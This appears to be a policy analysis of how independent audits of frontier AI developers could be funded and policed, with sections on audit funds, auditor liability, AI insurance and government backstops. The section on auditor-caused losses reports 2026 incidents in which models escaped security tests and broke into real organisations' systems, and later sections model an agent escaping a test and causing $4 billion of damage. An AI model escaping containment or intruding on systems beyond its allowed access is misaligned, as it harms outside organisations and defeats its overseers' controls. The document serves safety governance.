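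In such a small market, auditors paid by their clients would struggle to meet the independence rules used in accounting. Those rules typically treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's yearly fees. In the running example, each of five equal clients provides 20%. To keep every client below 15%, the auditor would need at least seven of equal size, which means all the large developers counted earlier. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier auditing may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other work to reduce their dependence. With a levy or a pool, no single developer would be responsible for paying the auditor.

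### The AI Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes an industry levy in more detail. Frontier developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding.

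The fund would set minimum qualifications for assessors, approve methods and update them as the technology changed. It would also rotate assessors after a set period, and assessors would have a protected way to report interference by a developer.

Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie estimated that this would be $10 million to $50 million for each leading company, based on yearly capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. They note that large listed American companies pay similar amounts for financial audits.

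Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that the four companies' planned spending was 77% above the previous year's $410 billion. At 0.05%, they alone would contribute about $363 million, compared with $205 million based on the previous year's spending. This is an upper estimate, because some of the money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services. If half of it counted as spending on general-purpose AI, the fund would receive about $181 million from them.

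The $363 million is far more than auditors could sensibly spend today. The yearly audits of seven developers priced earlier would cost at most $15 million. At AVERI's budget per employee, the full sum would pay for almost 800 people, probably more specialists than the whole field has. A fund that tried to spend it all quickly would bid up salaries or accept poor work. A rate of 0.002% would raise $14.5 million from the four companies, enough for the five audits a year in the running example. A higher rate would make sense if the fund saved the surplus, trained new auditors or developed methods for AAL-3.

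Capital spending is also an uneven basis for a levy. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so a cloud company could pay for the data centre in which another company trains a riskier model. A levy on all computing spending, whether the computers are owned or rented, would be fairer. Contributions would also fall in an investment slump, when auditors might need them most. A government could guarantee the fund a minimum income, which would give auditors steady demand without tying them to any one developer.

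The fund would be voluntary, so its largest contributors could threaten to leave if they disliked its assessors. Koivula and Tlaie took inspiration from Germany, where a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 led more than 20 businessmen to found an association that inspected and insured boilers. Boiler owners had good reason to pay, since an explosion could destroy their own premises. AI developers would bear a smaller share of the harm from a serious accident, so they may be less willing to pay unless the law requires it.

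### Checking the auditors

Accreditation is the usual first step in keeping out incompetent auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with additional specialist qualifications in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. They hope to train academic researchers, who have many of the technical skills and might welcome the income. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends regular tests of competence, public lists of members, a complaints procedure and published disciplinary decisions.

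A certificate shows what an auditor can do, but not whether it did the work. To check that, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The United States set up this private non-profit body in 2002, after the accounting scandal at Enron, an energy company that also paid its auditor millions in consulting fees. The PCAOB decides who may audit listed companies, investigates failures and imposes fines.

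The AI version would set standards with government approval, examine completed audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Brundage and colleagues want several governments to share the power to appoint its board, and want a substantial number of board members to come from outside both AI and auditing. But its inspectors would be hard to find, because they would need the same skills as the auditors. In a market with five audits a year, they would also know everyone they inspected.

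Inspection may not be enough while companies still choose their auditors. Brundage and colleagues describe audits before the 2008 financial crisis as "rubber stamping", although the PCAOB had existed for several years by then. Three former chairmen of the US financial regulator had wanted companies to change auditors at fixed intervals, but Congress left this out of the 2002 law.

Gujarat's old system required plants to change audit firms after three years, but they could replace one lenient firm with another. Rotation would work better if someone else chose the replacement. Rotation would be impossible with only one frontier auditor in the market. With two, each would know which clients it would take over next, and it might hesitate to criticise its rival's work because that rival would soon review its own.

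### When the auditor causes the loss

Even an honest auditor can do damage. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got out of security tests overseen by Irregular, an outside testing company, and in some cases broke into real organisations' systems. A full audit would include similar tests. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive blamed human error and time pressure for incorrectly set up security controls.

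Anthropic found three cases after reviewing 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April, but the company only began looking on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. A tester's error can therefore go unnoticed for months. The four developers also shared a supplier, so a single mistake affected all of them. That risk is hard to avoid in a market with one or two auditors.

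The companies involved assigned blame differently. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its cases to a misunderstanding with the tester. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Public testers can evidently make mistakes too, since the same article mentions an incident in which Britain's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a test of an OpenAI model.

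Irregular says it told all four developers about the incidents in late July, but the developers told the public separately over about seven weeks, with Google last (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). In early August, Irregular would not say whether the problem had affected other clients. Martin (2026) noted in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that questions about legal liability and disclosure standards were still unanswered.

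If auditors had to pay for every loss connected with their work, few would agree to audit the riskiest systems. A $10 million court award would exceed what the auditor in the example earns, after running costs, from 12 audits, and an accident could cost far more. Developers might also sue auditors, for instance if an unfavourable report lowers a company's share price. But an auditor that never had to pay for its mistakes would have less reason to avoid them.

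Brundage and colleagues favour a limited "safe harbour", which would protect auditors from legal claims if they acted in good faith and followed accepted practice. It would also stop developers from suspending the accounts of researchers doing legitimate safety tests. Brundage and colleagues want to avoid a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm that the audit should have covered. The Partnership on AI would require assurers to carry professional indemnity insurance, but only once insurers offer suitable policies.

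### Conditions for a subsidy

A subsidy contract can prevent a developer from choosing its own auditor, even if no law does so yet. An independent panel could draw an accredited auditor by lot and assign it to the developer for three years. The developer could object only on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a security problem. The developer's fee and the public money would go into a pool, which would pay the auditor a fixed amount regardless of its findings. Lead auditors should own no shares in the developer, sell it no consulting services, and sign the report in their own names.

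The contract should list the systems, documents and staff that the auditor must have access to. If the developer refused access, the auditor would report this in the public summary, and the developer would have to repay the subsidy. The auditor would still receive its fee, because otherwise it could lose money by reporting the refusal. The panel could hold back 10% of the fee, or $280,000 in the example, until it had decided whether to repeat the audit and, if so, had seen the result.

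Dangerous tests need extra conditions. Someone outside the test team should confirm that the test system is isolated before a model starts, and the auditor should be allowed to stop the test without losing its fee. If a model escapes, the auditor should have to report it to the government and the affected organisations within a few days. The contract could make the auditor liable up to a fixed amount for ordinary mistakes, and without limit for deliberate deception or recklessness. A bonus for finishing early would be a bad idea, because time pressure seems to have played a role in 2026.

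Good supervision would make the audits more expensive. Having a second auditor repeat one audit in five, at the full running cost of $2 million, would add $400,000 to the average cost of an audit. The break-even price with five buyers would rise from $2.8 million to $3.2 million, more than the $3 million that the audit is worth to each developer. Repeating only half of the work in each repeat audit would lower the price to $3 million, leaving no room for any other expense. The government could instead pay for full repeats, at $2 million a year, but it would have to keep paying after the rest of the subsidy ended.

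## How audits feed insurance, and when insurance pays for audits

A developer that cannot recover the price of an audit from its customers may recover some of it from its insurer. An audit can affect every part of underwriting, which is an insurer's decision whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions.

### From audit finding to insurance claim

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's coding agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, can sometimes reach the open internet from a test environment that should be sealed. The developer has applied for insurance against damage its models do to other people's systems.

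The underwriter first decides whether to offer any cover. Armilla, which sells AI insurance, told a panel at techUK, a technology trade body in London, that it had turned down some applicants because their controls were immature and they used AI in ways whose risks it couldn't confidently assess (Buckley, 2026, *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation*). It often refers such companies to advisers and may reconsider them later. In the example, the underwriter could refuse cover until the developer closes the gap and the auditor confirms the fix.

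The repair also affects the price, because the underwriter can now assume a lower chance of a claim. It may raise the limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. An insurer that does not know how much damage an escaped agent could do will keep the limit low, but an audit report that explains which systems the agent could reach gives it a reason to offer more.

The insurer can then attach conditions, such as keeping the agent's environment isolated and retesting it after each major release. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model for its declared purpose. Frontier developers replace their models several times a year, so under such a policy they might need a new audit each time. That would give auditors regular work, though mainly on the insured models rather than unreleased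 ones inside the company.

If the agent later escapes and does damage, the insurer will compare the incident with the developer's statements in its insurance application. Underwriters now ask AI companies for evaluation results and model cards (short descriptions of a model and its tests). Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), an interview with a lawyer who pursues insurance claims, explains that such statements can become warranties, and an insurer may refuse a claim if a warranty proves false. If a developer declared its test environment sealed after its auditor had found a gap, the insurer would probably pay nothing.

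Insurance gives some developers a reason not to look for faults. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could use a safety problem reported inside a company to refuse to cover its directors, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers could reduce the fear of losing cover by agreeing in advance that a disclosed fault will not affect a claim if the developer repairs it by a set date.

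### How much cover makes an audit worth buying

Suppose that half of all developers are safer, with a 1% chance each year of a loss that uses up their whole policy, and the other half are riskier, with a 3% chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to assume 2% for everyone. Ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit, it charges each developer 2% of the limit. If an audit shows that a developer is one of the safer ones, the premium falls to 1%:

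saving = limit × (2% − 1%)

| Limit of the policy | Yearly premium without an audit | Yearly premium for an audited safer developer | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $0.5 million | $0.25 million | $0.25 million |
| $50 million | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| $200 million | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $280 million | $5.6 million | $2.8 million | $2.8 million |
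| $300 million | $6 million | $3 million | $3 million |

An audit in the running example costs $2.8 million, so the premium saving pays for it only if the policy limit is at least $280 million. With $200 million of cover, a safer developer that bought an audit just to lower its premium would lose $800,000 a year.

The result depends heavily on the assumed chances of a loss. If they were 5% and 15%, an audit would pay for itself with $56 million of cover. Savings on insurance also don't have to pay the whole fee. A developer that already gains $1.5 million from an audit through sales and reputation needs to save only another $1.3 million, which takes $130 million of cover.

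Halving the premium on a $50 million policy would save a developer enough to buy a typical AAL-1 audit, which costs $300,000 to $600,000. But an insurer would be unwise to halve a premium on the basis of such a limited audit. Mistakes also quickly reduce an audit's value. Suppose insurers required every applicant to be audited, and a quarter of the riskier developers passed by mistake. The developers that passed would then have an average risk of 1.4%, and a safer developer with $300 million of cover would save $1.8 million, instead of the $3 million it would save if no riskier developers passed.

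Riskier developers have little reason to buy an audit that would only raise their premiums, although some might buy one to find and fix their faults. If only the three safer developers in a market of six hired the auditor, each audit would cost $3.33 million and each policy would need a limit of $333 million. A developer could also commission an audit, dislike the result and apply for cover without disclosing the audit, so insurers would have to ask every applicant about past audits.

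Once audits were common, however, insurers would treat the lack of one as a bad sign. If all three safer developers had audits, the insurer could charge the other three developers 3% of their cover. A safer developer with $200 million of cover that gave up its audit would then pay a premium of $6 million instead of $2 million. Avoiding that $4 million increase would justify paying $3.33 million for the audit. When unaudited companies paid only $4 million, an audit would have saved the same developer just $2 million, so it would not have bought one.

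With insurance limits between about $167 million and $333 million, developers might never start buying audits to lower their premiums, but they would continue if something else, such as temporary public support, got them started. With $200 million of cover, however, the safer developers would then pay $5.33 million a year for insurance and audits together, compared with $4 million before anyone had an audit.

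### Which insurers exclude AI losses

Most business insurance does not mention AI. Aon, a large insurance broker, estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under such "silent" cover, Hindustan Times reports. Insurers that do not ask customers about AI also do not ask them for AI audits.

Some insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three of them. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from a company's general liability policy. A narrower one removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, and another removes coverage for injury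 and damage caused by a company's products or finished work. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* names eight groups that have filed AI exclusions with state regulators: Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, W.R. Berkley, Great American and Fairfax. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because of an unproven allegation. CSIS cites a report in *The Information* that regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests by April 2026.

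Insurers are permitted to exclude AI losses much more often than they actually do. Bloomberg Law cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026, but describes their rollout as limited. AIG has said that it has no current plans to use its exclusion, and that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Marsh, the biggest broker, wrote to leading insurers that it would advise clients facing AI exclusions to go elsewhere.

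CSIS also reproduces a chart from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that compares how eight types of policy treat 14 kinds of AI risk. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. A company can still be insured against a risk that most policies exclude, because it needs only one policy to cover a given loss. An employer sued over a biased AI hiring tool can still claim on its employment policy, even if its cyber policy excludes the case.

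Excluding AI losses from general insurance policies may help auditors. A company whose existing policies implicitly cover those losses has little reason to pay for a separate AI policy. If insurers exclude them, the company may have to buy one from an insurer that wants evidence, such as an audit. In cyber insurance, exclusions came first and a separate product later.

### Who sells AI cover

A few specialist sellers already offer separate AI policies. The table lists their main terms, which are largely the sellers' own claims. A spokesman for the reinsurer Munich Re told the *Wall Street Journal* its policy limit, in an article republished by Hindustan Times. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage as reinsurers struggle to* gives Armilla's limit, and CSIS gives the limit for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

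| Seller | What the policy covers | Limit for each customer | What the seller examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs worse than an agreed standard | Up to $50 million | The system's accuracy or error rate |
| Armilla, backed by Lloyd's of London | Poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations | $25 million or more | The AI system itself, as well as the company's procedures |
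| AIUC | Losses caused by AI agents | Up to $50 million | Audits and attack tests against AIUC's own standard |

Other insurers have added AI cover to existing products. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. AXA XL's 2024 extension applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. Testudo, a start-up, sells lawsuit cover to larger companies that use generative AI.

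AIUC comes closest to combining audits and insurance. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched with $15 million from investors, including an Anthropic co-founder, to provide insurance, audits and certification together. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a promotional profile by whyyoushouldjoin, says the company ties its underwriting to audit results. This could make audits more useful, but a company that sells both the policy and the certificate also has a reason to pass its customers.

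An insurer's interest in accurate audits also weakens if the company that chooses the customers is not the one that pays the claims. Armilla is a managing general agent, which selects and prices risks on behalf of insurers that provide the capital. Those insurers would need to check its work or make its income depend on later claims.

Munich Re's approach is hard to apply to a frontier developer's most serious risks. An insurer can measure how often a mortgage-screening tool makes a mistake and pay if the rate rises above 2%, but it has no comparable rate for a model that might help one customer in ten million build a weapon.

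### Cover for frontier developers

Most of these policies are for companies that use AI or build products on it, but frontier developers have some cover for their own risks. CSIS cites a *Financial Times* report from October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell specialist policies to the major AI companies, which use them to reassure regulators and investors. Insurers often base policies for AI risks on simulated tests that amount to "a de facto audit". The terms of the policies sold to frontier developers are mostly secret.

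The cover is small compared with what a frontier developer could owe. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and Sellers (2026) reports that its insurance did not pay for all of it (*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole might lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also said it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all (National Law Review, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

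Companies list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits. But people who sell AI insurance give a similar account. Testudo's chief executive told the *Wall Street Journal* that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could find it, according to the article in Hindustan Times. He has an interest in showing that demand is strong, but no similar interest in admitting that his industry can't meet it.

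OpenAI's reported $300 million policy is just above the $280 million threshold in the example, but the example's numbers are made up, so this may be a coincidence. Several insurers probably share a policy that large. If six insurers each provided $50 million, an audit would save OpenAI $3 million only if all six accepted the same report. An insurer that insisted on its own tests would reduce the saving and add to OpenAI's work.

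Insurers may also worry about different losses from the ones auditors examine. Anthropic's largest known payout was over copyright, which is not among the risks that Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover. Auditors would be more useful to insurers in cases about chatbots and suicide, or about agents that break into other companies' systems.

A developer that cannot find enough insurance may set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. CSIS says OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly looked into setting one up. A captive has no independent reason to ask for an audit, since it belongs to the company that would have to pay for the audit. An outside reinsurer that took on part of the captive's risk could still ask for one.

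### The dispute over insurers as private regulators

Even if developers could buy more cover, insurers might not use it to make AI safer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw a pessimistic lesson from cyber insurance in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*. As CSIS summarises their research, cyber insurers competed by offering lower prices and broader cover, asked for little security in return, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also paid customers' ransoms so routinely that they may have helped finance the criminals.

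Schwarcz and Wolff would prefer regulators to require standard data on AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to collect it. Their later essay, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), discusses a California law that requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, had focused on liability.

Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers have often made new technologies safer. He is a research fellow at AIUC, which would gain if governments agreed with him, but he says that he finished the research before joining and that AIUC did not fund it.

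Trout accepts that insurance can make customers careless, because someone else pays for their accidents. He argues that it can still reduce harm where customers were not careful enough to begin with. In eighteenth-century Philadelphia, fire insurers encouraged people to build in brick. A homeowner who did so also protected the neighbours, but wasn't paid for protecting them. An insurer that covered the whole street would benefit from that protection because it would pay fewer claims.

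Each developer would rather let a rival pay for the first audit of a new risk, but an insurer that covers several developers could pay for an audit method once and use it for all of them. The insurer would need to cover a large share of the market to recover the cost, and no insurer currently seems to have that share.

Trout's other examples are harder to interpret. Car insurers paid for crash ratings and lobbied for airbags, and deaths per mile fell by 90% over the twentieth century. Better roads, emergency medicine and drink-driving laws also helped, so the insurers' share of the decline is unknown. Workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. But insurers did this because new laws in the 1910s had made employers liable for injuries, so the example is better evidence for combining insurance with liability law than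 for insurance alone.

Nuclear power is his best answer to the claim that insurers cannot price a risk without past losses. By the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government report put it at once in 20,000 years. The insurers were roughly right. But they were judging a limited number of similar plants under a strict regulator, and reactor designs don't change every few months as AI models do.

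Trout adds that insurers may restrain AI companies even if they price each one badly, because a premium that rises with the size of a business makes expansion more expensive. In the premium example, a riskier developer that doubled its limit from $200 million to $400 million as it grew would pay $8 million instead of $4 million, and a safer developer would pay the same increase. Such a premium might slow the industry, but it would not give anyone a reason to buy an audit.

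Trout also concedes that insurers sometimes find it cheaper to avoid blame than to prevent harm. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped outside investigators from giving their findings to the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An AI insurer might similarly discourage frank written audits. As a remedy, Trout proposes requiring more disclosure and settling in law who is liable for what.

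In comments on a Californian policy report, Weil and Arnold (2025) similarly argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. Developers don't need insurance for harm they don't have to pay for. For example, OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees from the previous 12 months, although it separately protects customers against some intellectual property claims.

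The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Trout thinks insurers would regulate AI well if governments arranged the market properly. He favours a mutual insurer owned by the developers, as does AIUC co-founder Dattani (2026) in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. Schwarcz and Wolff expect little from insurers as they are. Their prediction seems more likely to be right for the next few years, since most AI cover is still silent and frontier developers can buy only a fraction of the cover they need.

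### Whether cyber insurers reduced losses

Cyber insurance is the most relevant test, because software also changes quickly and insurers had few past losses to study when they began. But nobody seems to have measured well how much insurers' requirements reduced losses. People on both sides rely mostly on what insurers required and how the market behaved.

Insurers have changed some of companies' security habits. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, standard practice. Trout says insurers now agree on requiring it, along with software that detects attacks on individual computers. But companies had other reasons to adopt both measures, including the attacks themselves.

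Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. But insurers can make a profit by raising prices or excluding expensive losses, even if their customers suffer just as many attacks as before.

On the techUK panel that Buckley summarised, Lukasz Szpruch, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, described the usual result of competition between insurers. Insurers struggled to assess a company's security properly and relied on superficial questionnaires, and customers often chose the insurer that asked the fewest questions. Companies kept quiet about breaches for fear of lawsuits, so insurers learned less from those breaches, and even 15 to 20 years of records were a poor guide to new attacks.

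The most advanced cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems for weaknesses instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. CSIS says the industry never acquired the tools to verify customers' security, while Trout describes continuous scanning as a recent success. Both may be fair if scanning is new and limited to the better insurers. The move to scanning also suggests that an AI insurer should pay for repeated tests, since a yearly audit of a frontier model could be out of date within weeks.

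A convincing study of whether insurers' requirements reduce losses would compare similar companies whose insurers introduced the same requirement at different times, and count all their losses, including uninsured ones. British companies with a Cyber Essentials certificate have lower claims, but this does not show that certification reduces losses, because those companies chose to apply and may already have been more careful.

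### Why insurers and auditors wait for each other

The Partnership on AI concluded that insurance is "not a ready-made lever" for increasing the use of assurance. Insurers need many of the same things as auditors, and the assurance industry must develop further before insurers can do much to help it. The Partnership expects insurance and assurance to eventually support each other in a "virtuous circle" that will partly develop by itself. It also expects insurance to mainly cover legal liability, which excludes harms that nobody can sue over.

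Insurers will not discount premiums for audited developers until they have evidence that these developers cause smaller or fewer losses. Developers will not buy many audits to lower their premiums until insurers offer that discount. Without customers, auditors will not invest in tests for insurers, so nobody produces the evidence that insurers need.

The wait could be very long for frontier developers because there are so few of them. Suppose an insurer covers five developers for five years. If each has a 1% chance of a loss each year, there is a 78% chance that none of them has one over the whole period. If the yearly chance is 3%, the figure is still 47%. The insurer would therefore learn little from a clean record about whether it had covered safer or riskier developers.

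Insurers can learn much faster from ordinary companies that use AI. If 1,000 audited companies each had a 1% chance of a loss in a year and 1,000 unaudited companies each had a 3% chance, the insurer would expect about 10 claims from the first group and 30 from the second that year. It would still have to allow for other differences between the groups. Such data could show which test results predict losses, but those findings might not apply to audits of a frontier developer's internal models or the security of its weights.

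The size of losses is as hard to estimate as their frequency. In cases CSIS compares where AI produced false content or infringed copyright, the cost ranges from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, most answers rested on opinion rather than data. Respondents said insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI.

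Trout thinks people overstate the problem of missing data, because every new risk starts without any. Testers can attack a live AI system cheaply, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor, and insurers already know roughly what a lawsuit costs. If he is right, auditors could supply much of what insurers need before many losses have occurred. This would help most with frontier models that developers release to only a few partners. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has warned that underwriters can't examine such models properly and so "price uncertainty rather than risk".

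Insurers would still have to trust the tests. The techUK panel wanted common methods for evaluating AI systems, evidence that a system remains safe after the audit, and standard reports of incidents. Szpruch warned that without rigorous standards for audits, assurance firms would compete on price and turn their work into box-ticking. An insurer that saw several such audits fail might ignore the good ones too.

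Governments could shorten the wait without insuring anything themselves. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, which would give insurers some idea of how often incidents happen and how much they cost. If public money supports an audit, the contract could also require the developer to share the full report with its insurers in confidence. Several insurers could then use the same audit and compare its findings with later incidents, including near misses that never led to a claim. Developers would probably resist unless insurers promised not to refuse a claim because of a fault that the developer had disclosed and repaired.

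## State backing for AI insurance

OpenAI's reported $300 million of insurance would cover 7.5% of a $4 billion loss. Governments have dealt with similar gaps in cover for nuclear accidents and terrorism by providing a backstop, a promise to pay insured losses above a set amount. A backstop for AI could create demand for audits if the state required them, but could reduce demand if developers got it for free.

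### Why insurers avoid the largest losses

An insurer can cover a thousand houses in different towns because they are very unlikely to all burn down in the same year. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies against AI failures, for $5 million each, and each company has a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, worth $50 million. If all the companies use the same frontier model and fail together, the average cost is still $50 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $5 billion, so it needs access to that much money every year.

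Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. He was more worried that a fault in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once. Browne Jacobson's *Aon Calls For National AI Regulation Framework* (2025) reports that he had already warned American lawmakers about "unquantifiable aggregate exposures".

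*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports a similar limit, based on conversations with insurers. They might offer a developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the amount covered, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber insurance. At that price, $450 million of cover would cost $27–45 million a year. Trout expects hardly any insurers to sell cover much above $500 million.

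CSIS cites a Geneva Association assessment that applied a standard test of whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI failed on three points: the size of the worst possible loss, the lack of data on how often losses happen, and how little insurers know about their customers. An audit mainly helps with the last of these, and it can't reduce the worst possible loss if the safeguards fail anyway.

Insurers can also overlook a catastrophic risk completely. Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism under ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion. Trout reports that Chicago's O'Hare Airport then had to pay over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Some construction projects stopped because banks would not lend without terrorism insurance. Trout fears that an AI catastrophe could have a similar effect.

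Other experts are less worried. CSIS quotes the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who expect fears about uninsurable AI to prove "exaggerated or unwarranted" because a separate market will develop, as it did for cyber risks. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. But it suggests that catastrophes such as the collapse of critical infrastructure may need a government backstop.

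### A $4 billion loss, layer by layer

Suppose a developer's agent escapes during a test and damages thousands of companies' systems, and the developer is liable for $4 billion. The amount is plausible because the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion worldwide. The table shows how a four-layer backstop would divide this loss and two smaller ones.

| Who pays | Layer | $300 million loss | $1 billion loss | $4 billion loss |
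|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | First $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Private insurers | Next $450 million | $250 million | $450 million | $450 million |
| Industry pool | Next $2 billion | Nothing | $500 million | $2 billion |
| The state | Everything above $2.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $1.5 billion |

The pool collects money from developers after the accident. If five developers split the pool's share of the $4 billion loss equally, each pays $400 million, including the four that were not involved in the accident. The state pays only when the other layers are exhausted.

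The layers could be different sizes. CSIS describes a sketch by a coalition of insurers, AI researchers and others, in which the private layer is also about $500 million but the industry pool holds tens of billions of dollars. Under that plan, the state would pay nothing towards a $4 billion loss.

The law would have to define which events the state backing covers. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion. They settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. CSIS therefore wants the law to specify what kind of model failure qualifies, how large the losses must be, and which official decides.

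The law would also have to settle who is liable. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) explains that American courts have few precedents on whether a developer or its customer must pay for harm caused by a rogue agent. If a court held the customers liable, the developer's insurance might never pay out, and the backstop above it would not help the victims.

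### Who gains from the audit

Suppose the developer has a 1% chance of the $4 billion accident each year, and the $2.8 million audit from the running example halves that chance. The audit then reduces expected losses by $20 million a year.

| Who bears the loss | Share of the $4 billion | Yearly saving from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| The audited developer, including its pool payment | $450 million | $2.25 million |
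| Private insurers | $450 million | $2.25 million |
| The four other developers | $1.6 billion | $8 million |
| The state | $1.5 billion | $7.5 million |

If nobody rewards the developer for the audit, it would spend $2.8 million to save $2.25 million, so it will probably skip the audit. Without insurance or a backstop, the developer would have saved the full $20 million, provided it could pay for the whole accident. This weakening of the reason to prevent a loss when one is protected from it is called moral hazard.

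The effect is smaller for a developer that couldn't have paid the full damages anyway. If it had only $1 billion, it could lose no more than that, so an audit would save it $5 million even without insurance. The victims would bear the rest of the damages, or the government would step in to help them. Trout argues that governments already carry this risk for free, because nobody believes they would refuse disaster relief or let a critical industry collapse. A formal backstop would at least let the government ask for something in return.

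The state could charge each developer a yearly fee equal to its expected payment. An unaudited developer would pay $15 million and an audited one $7.5 million. Counting only the fee, the audited developer would save $4.7 million after paying for the audit. With five developers, the fee would support five audits a year, as many as the auditor in the running example needs.

Alternatively, the state could refuse to cover any developer without a recent audit. It would not need to calculate a discount, but a developer with little fear of a catastrophe might go without both the audit and the cover. To prevent that, the state could make cover compulsory. In either case, the state should choose or approve the auditor, since a developer could otherwise hire a lenient one to get cover.

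### Nuclear power and terrorism

Three backstops show what governments have asked for in return for their support. The amounts for the American Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents, are those in force in 2024. Those for the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) are from its 2019 renewal. Pool Re is a British reinsurer that covers other insurers for terrorism losses.

| | Price-Anderson | TRIA | Pool Re |
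|---|---|---|---|
| Private layers | $500 million of insurance per site, then up to about $158 million from the industry for each reactor | Each insurer pays a first share equal to 20% of its relevant yearly premiums, then 20% of the rest | Each insurer pays an agreed first share, then Pool Re pays from its fund |
| What the state does | Caps liability at the total of the private layers, about $16 billion, and leaves further help to Congress | Pays 80% above each insurer's first share, if total losses exceed $200 million, up to a $100 billion limit on the scheme | Lends Pool Re money if its fund runs out |
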